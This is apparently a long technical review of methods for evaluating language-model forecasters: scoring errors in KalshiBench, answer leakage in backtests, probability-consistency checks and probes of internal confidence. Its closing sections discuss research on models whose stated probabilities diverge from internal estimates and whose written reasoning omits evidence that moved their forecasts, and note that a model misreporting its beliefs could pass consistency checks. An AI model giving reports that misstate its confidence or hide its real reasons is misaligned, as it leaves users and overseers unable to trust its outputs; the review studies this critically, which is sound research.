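Two of the published figures for GPT-5.2 appear to contradict each other. One is an error rate of 27.7% when the model was more than 90% confident, which implies an accuracy of about 72%. The other, from the paper's reliability table, is an accuracy of 33.7% in the 90 to 100% confidence group.

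The prompt is the likely explanation. It asked for a yes or no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it apparently reported its confidence in its own answer instead. If it answered No and wrote 95, the scoring treated this as a 95% chance of Yes. If the event then didn't happen, the model received a Brier penalty of 0.95², or 0.90, when it should have received 0.05², or 0.0025. The 33.7% in the reliability table is the share of those questions that resolved Yes, not the share that GPT-5.2 got right.

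The paper gives enough detail to estimate what the scores would be if each number above 50 referred to the model's own answer. If c is the confidence in an answer, then

Brier score = average of c² − 2 × average of (c × correct) + accuracy,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For GPT-5.2 this comes to about 0.663 − 1.069 + 0.653, or 0.25. A similar calculation using the numbers as Nel scored them gives 0.43, in line with the published figure.

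| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published Brier score | Re-estimated Brier score | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 0.22 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | 0.22 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | 0.24 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | 0.25 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | 0.26 | 16.0 points |

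On this reading, Claude and DeepSeek both beat a forecaster who always says 40%, and Kimi roughly matches that forecaster. The models are still overconfident, but much less so than the published ECE figures suggest. The best evidence of overconfidence is the error rate above 90% confidence, because it treats a 5% chance of Yes and a 95% chance of Yes as equally confident, so it doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the prompt. At that level, a calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time, but these models were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

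The claim about reasoning is weaker, because GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst model after the correction and Nel never ran the same model with more and less reasoning. Metaculus made that comparison in spring 2026, and more reasoning improved the models' overall scores, though not necessarily their calibration.

### The comparison with superforecasters

Nel gives 0.15 to 0.20 as the typical Brier score of superforecasters and describes Claude's 0.227 as approaching it. The comparison isn't valid because the scores come from different questions. On ForecastBench's 2024 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored better than 0.15 but still clearly lost to the superforecasters. Superforecasters can also read the news, which the models in KalshiBench could not. Kalshi's prices on the 300 questions would have been a fairer human standard, but the paper doesn't report their score.

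The paper also gives superforecasters' ECE as 0.03 to 0.05. With 300 questions sorted into ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.06 by chance alone, so no model could reliably have matched the superforecasters' figure on this test.

### Why researchers replay past questions

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls live forecasting the gold standard but impractical for evaluating models quickly. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, in which they give a system the information available at a past date and ask it to forecast what happened next. They can score a new prompt or model immediately. They can also give every model the same questions, so they don't need to adjust scores for question difficulty as ForecastBench does.

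Backtests also let researchers run a system many times on one question. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. Its forecasts fell on both sides of 50% for 38% of the questions. A live contest that accepts one forecast per question can't separate this variation from a real difference between models.

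The main risk of backtesting is that a search engine may return the answer, because the event has already happened. KalshiBench avoided this risk by giving the models no search tools, but people who want forecasts will usually want the model to read the news first.

### How search results leak the answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model could have predicted, on 1 March, the winner of a football match on 5 March. She runs the test in June and limits the search engine to pages dated before 2 March. The search returns a page that was published on 1 March as a preview of the match. The website has since replaced the preview with the final score but kept the original address and date, so the page passes the filter and the model reads the outcome it is supposed to predict.

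Google's date filter often lets through pages with information from after the cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited the filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 71% of questions, the filtered results included at least one page with strong leakage, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. In the conference version, they report that a model had a Brier score of 0.10 when it read the leaky pages and 0.24 when it read clean ones.

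Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, could compare filtered searches with what the same service had returned while the questions were open. They repeated the original searches for 60 settled questions, this time with date filters. The results from one search service, Exa, came close to stating the outcome for 92% of the questions. Exa's filter removed every page it had dated after the cutoff, but 61% of its results had no date and passed the filter. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with these results, compared with 0.224 with evidence that Tao and colleagues had saved beforehand from another service, Tavily.

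Leakage can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance of Yes on each of 100 questions, and only 70 resolve Yes, a gap of 20 points. Suppose it then finds the answers to half the questions through search, 35 Yes and 15 No, and changes those forecasts to 98% and 2%. It now has 85 forecasts of 90% or more. They average 93%, and 70 of them (82%) resolve Yes. The measured gap has fallen to 11 points, although the model is still overconfident by 20 points on the 50 questions it had to predict.

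Removing pages that mention later events doesn't fully solve the problem, because today's search engine still selects which old pages to show, and that selection can reflect what happened later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the results limited to dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which only became internationally famous during the COVID-19 pandemic.

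### Cutoffs and questions that give hints

A model may also remember outcomes from after its stated training cutoff. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and they don't guarantee that it knows nothing about later events. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. The model gave the correct date when told that its cutoff was November. They add that the model could have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

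They recommend leaving a gap of a few months between a model's stated cutoff and the questions. KalshiBench left no gap for two of its models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It lists both with cutoffs of October 2025, the month its questions began to resolve. The two models' low accuracy suggests that they had memorized few of the outcomes.

A question's inclusion in a set of resolved questions can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a researcher includes it in a set of resolved questions in 2025, a model that knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is No, because Yes would not yet be possible. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the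 same reason. They advise using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test.

Writing questions from old news stories creates another bias, because newspapers report what happened much more often than what didn't. The questions can also be so specific that they suggest the event happened. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. On one set of questions written from the news, simple classifiers got more than 80% right by exploiting such cues.

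### Many questions, few independent events

A large set of questions may contain much less evidence than it seems. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023, when the presidential election was a coin flip, forecasting American politics in 2025. The forecaster can bet on one winner and make every other forecast fit that guess. This has a 50% chance of giving excellent results and a much better chance of topping a leaderboard than reporting honest uncertainty does.

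Correlated outcomes affect calibration in the same way. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election, and a model gives each event a 50% chance. Depending on the result, either all 100 events happen or none do. The model's ECE is 0.50 either way, although its forecasts were right given what anyone could know. The usual error margins are calculated as if the questions were 100 separate tests, when there was only one.

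Benchmark designers can limit the number of questions about the same event. Nel allowed two per series of contracts on Kalshi, and Tao and colleagues allow one per event. But a war or a change in interest rates can still affect many questions, and KalshiBench covers only 46 days. Evaluators need to repeat the test over several periods to reduce this problem.

### Saving the evidence in advance

Newer benchmarks try to keep the speed of backtesting without the leaks. Bench to the Future 2, by Liptay and colleagues at the company FutureSearch, has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. The team saved about 10,000 web pages for each question soon after writing it. The models search this collection instead of the live web, so they can't read anything published later. FutureSearch warns that even rigorous backtesting doesn't guarantee accuracy in the real world.

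The collection protects against leaks through search, but a model may still remember outcomes from its training data. When Liptay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, it seemed to use knowledge of the outcomes. Every benchmark of this kind expires as developers train newer models, and replacing it requires saving another collection before the next set of events.

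In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) designed FABench so that researchers can build a new set of questions for a past date even if they hadn't planned one at the time. Its first release has 287 questions, to be answered as of 1 July 2026. Models can search about 20 million news pages that a public archive had captured before that date, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. They can also search the live web, but another model first checks each page for information from after 1 July. The checking model is not given the question, because a model that had the answer might remove a genuine prediction just because it had turned out to be correct.

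The check withheld 16% of pages. When Wang and colleagues repeated it on about 3,000 pages with more reasoning, only 0.5% passed the first check but failed the second for revealing later events. Models with only the archive still improved about four-fifths as much as models with both the archive and search. The archive can't contain later news, so leaks through search can't explain most of the improvement.

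FABench is weaker in other respects. An AI system wrote some of its questions while searching the open web, where the outcomes were visible, and 62% of the questions resolved Yes. Claude Opus 5.5's stated cutoff of June 2026 falls just before the forecast date. It was the most accurate of the models tested without search, but only by a small margin, so there is little sign that it remembered the outcomes.

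ForecastGym is a benchmark that preserves search results. Starting on 14 September 2026, Tao and colleagues ran the same initial queries for 150 open questions on four search services every two days, and saved the pages each service returned and their ranking. They also hide any result that shows the question's market price, to prevent the copying seen on ForecastBench. Researchers can use only the saved questions and searches, but they can replay them with any model released before the outcomes were known.

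### Whether current models are overconfident

Calibration error on these benchmarks varies a lot with the model and with the evidence it reads. The results do not support a general claim that current models are badly overconfident, at least when the models can search.

Liptay and colleagues tested four models from early 2026 and used Murphy's method to split the models' Brier scores into reliability and resolution. The square root of the reliability term gives the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency.

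| Model, with search | Brier score | Reliability (lower is better) | Typical gap | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 7 points | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 11 points | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 10 points | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 5 points | 0.039 |

Of the four models, Grok was the best calibrated but had the lowest resolution, so a buyer who chose by calibration alone would have picked the worst forecaster.

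The models' calibration also changed when they worked from summaries prepared by another system instead of doing their own research. On nearly the same questions, GPT-5.4's typical gap rose from 10 to 16 points and Grok's from 5 to 14. Liptay and colleagues could not explain why. These changes mean that a calibration score applies to a model in a particular setup and may not carry over to a product that finds its information differently.

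The most recent models with published ECE figures are in FABench. GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although their accuracy was similar. On a test about the size of KalshiBench, a perfectly calibrated model could get Astra's ECE by chance, but Opus 5.5's is too large for chance to explain if the questions are mostly independent. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 was overconfident, too cautious or biased towards Yes or No.

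Search explains part of the contrast with KalshiBench, whose models had no access to search. FABench tested eight models both with and without search, and search lowered the ECE of seven. The ECE of the eighth, Qwen3.6-35B, rose from 0.125 to 0.139. It was the smallest model by active parameters and the weakest forecaster.

On ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four models released between June and September 2026. The average was as well calibrated as the market price, but its resolution was about half the market's. Averaging often cancels out individual errors, so this result doesn't show that each model was well calibrated. Claude Sonnet 5 wasn't, since events it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time.

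The choice of questions may have made that figure worse. Tao and colleagues left out questions that the market initially priced below 10% or above 90%. This removed many events that really had a 5% chance but kept events that the model wrongly thought unlikely. The selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since in at least one case Claude treated undated pages about a 2018 match as news about the coming one. With search results from Exa instead of Tavily, its Brier score improved significantly and came close to those of the other models.

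Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, finding "small calibration errors" for many models on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark. They gave every model the same news and the current market prices, so a model could have been well calibrated by copying those prices. Their 1,367 events also contain 72,136 yes/no questions, about 53 per event. One event is the NBA championship, with a question about whether each of the 30 teams will win. A forecaster who gave every team a 1 in 30 chance would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about basketball.

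Running KalshiBench again on today's models would not show whether they have improved, because the questions and answers are public and the events happened in 2025, before the latest models' training cutoffs. A fair comparison needs new questions, put to the same models with and without search, and a prompt that makes clear whether the number is the probability of Yes or the probability that the model's own answer is correct.

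## Consistency checks: testing forecasts when no outcome is available

Retrospective tests shorten the wait for outcomes, but evaluators can't score some of the most useful forecasts in time, or at all. Nobody will know for decades how good a model's forecasts for 2060 are. Evaluators can score a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election, only if the condition comes true. A government that wants to know what a policy would change can see what happens with the policy or without it, but not both.

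Consistency checks can partly substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes. The evaluator asks a model several logically related questions and tests whether the answers obey the laws of probability. If they don't, the evaluator knows that at least one answer is wrong without waiting for the outcomes, but answers that pass the test may still all be wrong.

### Where outcome scores run out

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year ago, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author spoke to people there. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The Institute's experts expect gradual improvement. They think current systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how the systems compare with an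 average smart person. This second-hand account gives no figures, but the Institute is working on a benchmark that should provide some.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. For example, a recession may make a Democratic victory more likely and then continue after the election. A forecaster should then expect a worse economy if the Democrats win, even though their victory would not have caused it. One remedy is to also condition the forecast on the state of the economy and other possible causes. Ten such yes/no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works.

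FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* takes a narrower approach, covering only decisions that one person will make soon and cannot easily undo, and for which the forecaster has the full context. Full context matters because a forecaster who already knows why the decision might go either way learns little else about the world from the choice. The company describes its system as empirically validated, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

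The Institute tests causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete for territory and technology. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they see what happens with and without the change. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. In two pilots, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. For all nine models, taking the change into account brought forecasts closer on average to what happened in the altered game.

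The adjustment can still fall far short. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 on questions about the switch to a republic, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. It scored 0.165 when the "if" clause changed nothing in the game, so the conditional wording alone didn't cause the worse score. Lee and colleagues present these pilots as demonstrations, and results from a game with rule-based opponents may not carry over to the real world.

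The game also shows that forecasts are less accurate for more distant events. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, but 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210, both worse than always answering 50%. Stronger models may not fix this, since Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, as in finance and epidemics.

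Outcomes are available for forecasts of AI progress, and those forecasts have been poor. Astral Codex Ten writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a short list of famous math problems) that year. Some experts don't think AI is especially hard to forecast. They argue that events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and that many misses may amount to one large error because AI's various abilities improve together. Others suspect that the method that usually wins, starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI, where broad theories about the effects of scale have done better.

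The Institute's experts said that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow from the assumption. Evaluators can at least test whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other.

### A bet the model is sure to lose

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to an event and a 50% chance to its negation. Someone can sell it one ticket for $0.60 that pays $1.00 if the event happens, and another for $0.50 that pays $1.00 if it doesn't. Both prices are fair by the model's own probabilities, but the seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1.00 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a forecaster is vulnerable to one exactly when its probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce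 them all.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. The seller's profit won't serve as it stands, because a seller who faces fixed prices could repeat the bet and win without limit. They therefore imagine a market in which prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from F to p gains ln p − ln F if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − F) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee over all the related questions. For an event to which the model gives probability a, and its negation, to which it gives b,

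arbitrage measure = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

This measure is zero when a and b add up to 1. For 60% and 50% it is about 0.01, which the trader earns by moving the prices to about 55% and 45%. Since the gains are differences in log scores, the measure is also the amount by which the forecasts could improve. Replacing the model's two answers with 55% and 45% would raise the total log score by about 0.01 whether or not the event happened.

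Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the arbitrage measure is 0.01 or more. The measure penalizes errors near certainty more heavily, as the log score does. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but their arbitrage measure is 0.057.

### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

The researchers started with 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All had resolved after the tested models' training cutoffs, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. They used GPT-4o to turn these into sets of related questions. To remove unrelated combinations, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated how relevant the questions in each set were to one another. Another check removed sets without the intended logical relation. The forecasting models then answered each question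 separately.

The table gives five of the ten checks, with the correlation between forecasters' arbitrage measures and their Brier scores. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | What consistency requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
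| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | "P and Q" is no likelier than P or Q alone, and at least P + Q − 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q", weighted by the chances of Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

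The conditional check predicted accuracy best. Under this check, a model that gives a party a 50% chance of winning the House, and a tax cut a 40% chance if the party wins, must give a 20% chance to both happening. Forecasters who followed this rule more closely were more accurate on both sets of questions. Forecasters who did better on the negation check were more accurate on one set but less accurate on the other.

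These correlations come from only about a dozen forecasters, several of which were the same model with a different prompt. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.55 with Brier scores on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together therefore predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did, although the conditional check did considerably better.

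The models are now old, but they were far from consistent even when they reasoned at length. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on platform questions. The researchers also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and evaluators can run these checks without waiting for the answers.

A later test, reported in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), found a closer link with accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. In each of 100 cases, every model answered 14 questions, such as how likely the return was to fall within a given range. They measured the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. This equals the smallest margin that would make the whole set of answers coherent if each answer could move by up to that amount. The average was 0.2 percentage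 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, even though the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Coherence separated the models much more clearly, with statistically significant differences for 101 of the 105 pairs, compared with 32 for the Brier score. However, coherence depends heavily on the prompt. Irrelevant details could make the answers ten times as incoherent, and adding a real news headline also made them less coherent.

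Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in a separate session. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses ForecastBench questions to compare answers from separate sessions with answers from a single chat, and treats separate sessions as the stronger test. In a single chat, a model can see its earlier answers and make later ones match, so passing is weaker evidence of consistency. The kind of check also matters. Yang and colleagues found that most models on Prophet Arena did very well on two simple checks, which compared the possible outcomes of a single event.

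### Whether forecasts change as they should

Consistency also applies over time. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance today, tomorrow's news might move the forecast to 90% or 50%. But the possible revisions should average to zero, because a forecaster who expects to end up at 80% on average should already say 80%. A rational forecaster's revisions therefore can't be predicted from its starting probability. This is called the martingale property.

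He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this by fitting a straight line over many questions:

revision = constant + M × starting probability.

For a rational forecaster, M should be close to zero. A positive M means that forecasts that start high tend to get higher revisions than those that start low, as happens when a forecaster looks for reasons to support a first impression. With M at 0.05, a forecast that starts at 80% gets a revision two percentage points higher than one that starts at 40%.

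They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, on debates from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, and on decisions about conference papers. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each step. When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions, M was positive in all 18 combinations and statistically significant in 15. It was small, however, averaging 0.037 per reasoning step. It averaged 0.103 on the Reddit debates. When a model debated a copy of itself about a forecast, none of the results was statistically significant.

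M can be positive even if a model isn't stubborn, because the model might start with a cautious guess and grow more confident as it reasons. But He and colleagues also found that forecasts were less accurate in setups where M was further from zero, which would be surprising if the models were only correcting their initial caution. The researchers examined revisions that came from the model's own reasoning, so the results don't show how models respond to news.

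A model that ignored all news would never revise its forecasts, so it would get a perfect score of zero on this test. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, which can detect this failure. It pairs Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items, each of which appeared shortly before someone commented on the question. The model forecasts once without the news and once with it, and the evaluators compare its revision with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. This method doesn't require the outcome, but it relies on the crowd's forecasts being trustworthy.

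Yuan, Ding and Vlachos conclude that models often revise in the right direction but by too little. Their figures give little support to the claim about direction. The best model matched the crowd's direction 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing at random among up, down and no change. One model rose from 34% to nearly 49% when asked directly which way the news should move the forecast. The model could evidently use information in the news that its probabilities did not reflect.

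The size of the revisions is harder to judge because models gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, while the researchers converted the crowd's probabilities to a scale on which certainty counts as only 0.73. They also tested only small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current leading systems.

### Consistent answers from a model that knows nothing

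A model that gives 50% to every question passes the negation check, because its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100%, but its answers give no information about what will happen. It would also pass six of Paleka and colleagues' other nine checks, including conjunction and expected evidence.

The model fails the conditional check because it gives 50% for the first event, 50% for the second event given the first, and 50% for both, when the probability of both should be 25%. The arbitrage measure for these answers is about 0.07, seven times the threshold. The three checks this model fails are also the three whose arbitrage measures correlated best with accuracy on the news questions, possibly because a model can't pass them just by giving answers near 50%.

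Adding more checks closes this loophole but leaves others. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's answers will be coherent no matter how many questions an evaluator adds, because they all describe the same imaginary world. A model that systematically misreported its beliefs could pass the checks in the same way.

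### Training for consistency

The correlations above come from models not trained on these checks. A model trained to pass them may learn to do so without becoming more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues saw signs of this when they built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its answer with the trader's corrected price. The system became more consistent on the checks used for the corrections, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. They suggest training against an opponent that looks for checks the model will fail. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a penalty based on a general theorem about coherence instead of a few separate checks. Either approach would make it harder for a model to learn only the checks it is tested on, but neither would penalize forecasts that are coherent but wrong.

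Training can improve consistency and accuracy together if it also uses outcomes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts that GPT-5.1 made using web search. For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as its negation or a version with a higher threshold, and GPT-5.1 forecast those too. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and produced a revised probability. They trained this model to minimize a combination of its Brier score on the original questions, the contradictions among its answers, and its distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

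The researchers tested this way of revising forecasts on 1,587 later questions. The table compares it with other methods applied to the same forecasts. The last column covers sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
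| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The trained model improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. When the researchers hid GPT-5.1's reasoning from the model, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain depended on that reasoning. Some of the gain could also come from information leaking through the search tool's date filter.

The last two methods removed every contradiction the researchers measured, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them worse. An evaluator who ranked the four methods by consistency alone would put the least accurate one in joint first place, and would need the outcomes to tell the top two apart.

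## Does the stated probability match what the model believes?

Researchers can use outcomes to show that a forecast was wrong and consistency checks to show that two forecasts contradict each other, but neither method shows whether the model had better information than it reported. Testing that requires evidence about the model's belief that doesn't come from the forecast itself. Researchers have looked for this evidence in the model's internal activity, in its answers to the same question in a neutral setting, and in how much it is willing to bet.

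### A probe for confidence

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those activations, without changing the model.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out right. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to forecast better. Some of the researchers work at Eternis and others at Goodfire, whose AI research agent ran the experiments under human review.

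The questions come from a public dataset called OpenForesight and ask for short answers, such as the stadium that will host a football match. The model usually gets five news articles with each question. It reasons in writing, gives an answer and states the probability that the answer is right. Sarfati and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 302 test questions.

Their best probe used activations from the 21st of the model's 36 layers, taken over the prompt and the written reasoning. They trained it with the log score on other questions, where they knew whether the model had answered correctly. They repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models from the GLM family. The table gives the ECE and a measure of discrimination called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than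 guessing.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probe was better calibrated than the stated probability for all three models. Eternis-Forecaster was overconfident mainly at the top of its range. When it stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. The probe's advantage was smaller on questions from sources it hadn't trained on. On a set based on Al Jazeera news, the probe's ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.178 for the stated probabilities.

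### A belief, or a better forecast?

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". On this view, the model has a well-calibrated internal estimate but states a different one.

Eternis-Forecaster's probe may be better calibrated than the stated probability simply because it learned from outcomes how often answers like these turn out right. A correction formula fitted to the same outcomes could turn a stated 93% into 70%, and 75% into 44%. Since the probe was no better than the stated probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, this correction might remove the probe's entire advantage. Such a formula would not reveal the model's true belief, so the probe's better calibration doesn't show that the probe does.

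The researchers did make this comparison in a separate test on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained to state calibrated confidence. After a correction, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

The GLM results are harder to explain away. A correction that keeps the stated probabilities in the same order can't improve their AUROC, yet the probe for GLM-4.5-Air did much better than the model's statements. Its lead remained when the researchers removed the runs in which the model had written down a probability midway through its reasoning. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that the stated probabilities did not. (For GLM-4.7-Flash, the lead in AUROC was no longer statistically significant after a similar check.)

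But information in the activations is a belief, in the sense used here, only if it guides the model's answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions about stadiums right and 20% of questions about dates. Its activations will show which type of question it is answering, because the model needs that information to answer. A probe trained on outcomes will learn to output 80% for stadiums and 20% for dates. But the model may never have treated dates as less certain, in which case the probe's output is a new forecast based on the model's information rather than a measure of what the model believes.

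Some results suggest this happened, at least in part. Probes that used activations from the end of the prompt, before Eternis-Forecaster had written any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. At that point all ten runs on a question look the same, so a probe can only tell easy questions from hard ones. Questions were easier when the articles contained the answer. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time on those questions and about 30% of the time on the others.

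Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels and found that these did no better than chance. This shows that the real probes had found a genuine pattern, but not that the model uses it. Three other controls would say more:

- Correct the stated probabilities using the same outcomes that the probe learns from, as in the mathematics test. If that closes the gap, the probe offers no evidence of a hidden belief.
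- Train a separate classifier on the same outcomes, but let it see only the text. If it matches the probe, anyone who had read the text and the outcomes could have made the same forecast.
- Change the activations that the probe relies on and see what the model does. If lowering the probe's estimate makes the model hedge, abstain or switch answers, the information does guide its behaviour.

The last is the most informative, because it tests the part of the definition that prediction alone can't reach.

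### Whether the written reasoning shows the evidence

People who want to know why a model gave 70% usually read its reasoning. To test whether the reasoning shows what the forecast depends on, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts. They ran each version three times and compared the average forecast and the reasoning text with those from the full prompt.

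Removing the article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. Across all cases, changes in the forecast and in the reasoning were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

The 23% may be too high. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss an important new sentence amid the ordinary variation in wording. The forecasts also vary by chance. If a single run typically differs from the model's average by ten points, two averages of three runs will typically differ by about eight, even with identical prompts. Some of the 107 cases could therefore reflect only chance.

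The model was much more open about evidence that researchers had added to its prompts. They inserted a misleading article, written by Claude, into the prompts for 489 questions. In 81% of cases the model adopted the false evidence and cited it. In 15% it discussed the article but resisted it, and in only 2.5% (12 questions) it adopted the evidence without mentioning it. These results suggest that the model was candid about the added evidence but judged it poorly, since it accepted almost any plausible article.

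Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector" because its output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of all these cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change. The name is misleading, because in all 107 of those cases the stated probability changed when the article was removed, and the model left out only the reason. If the probe does read a belief, its agreement with the stated probability suggests that the stated probability changed with the belief.

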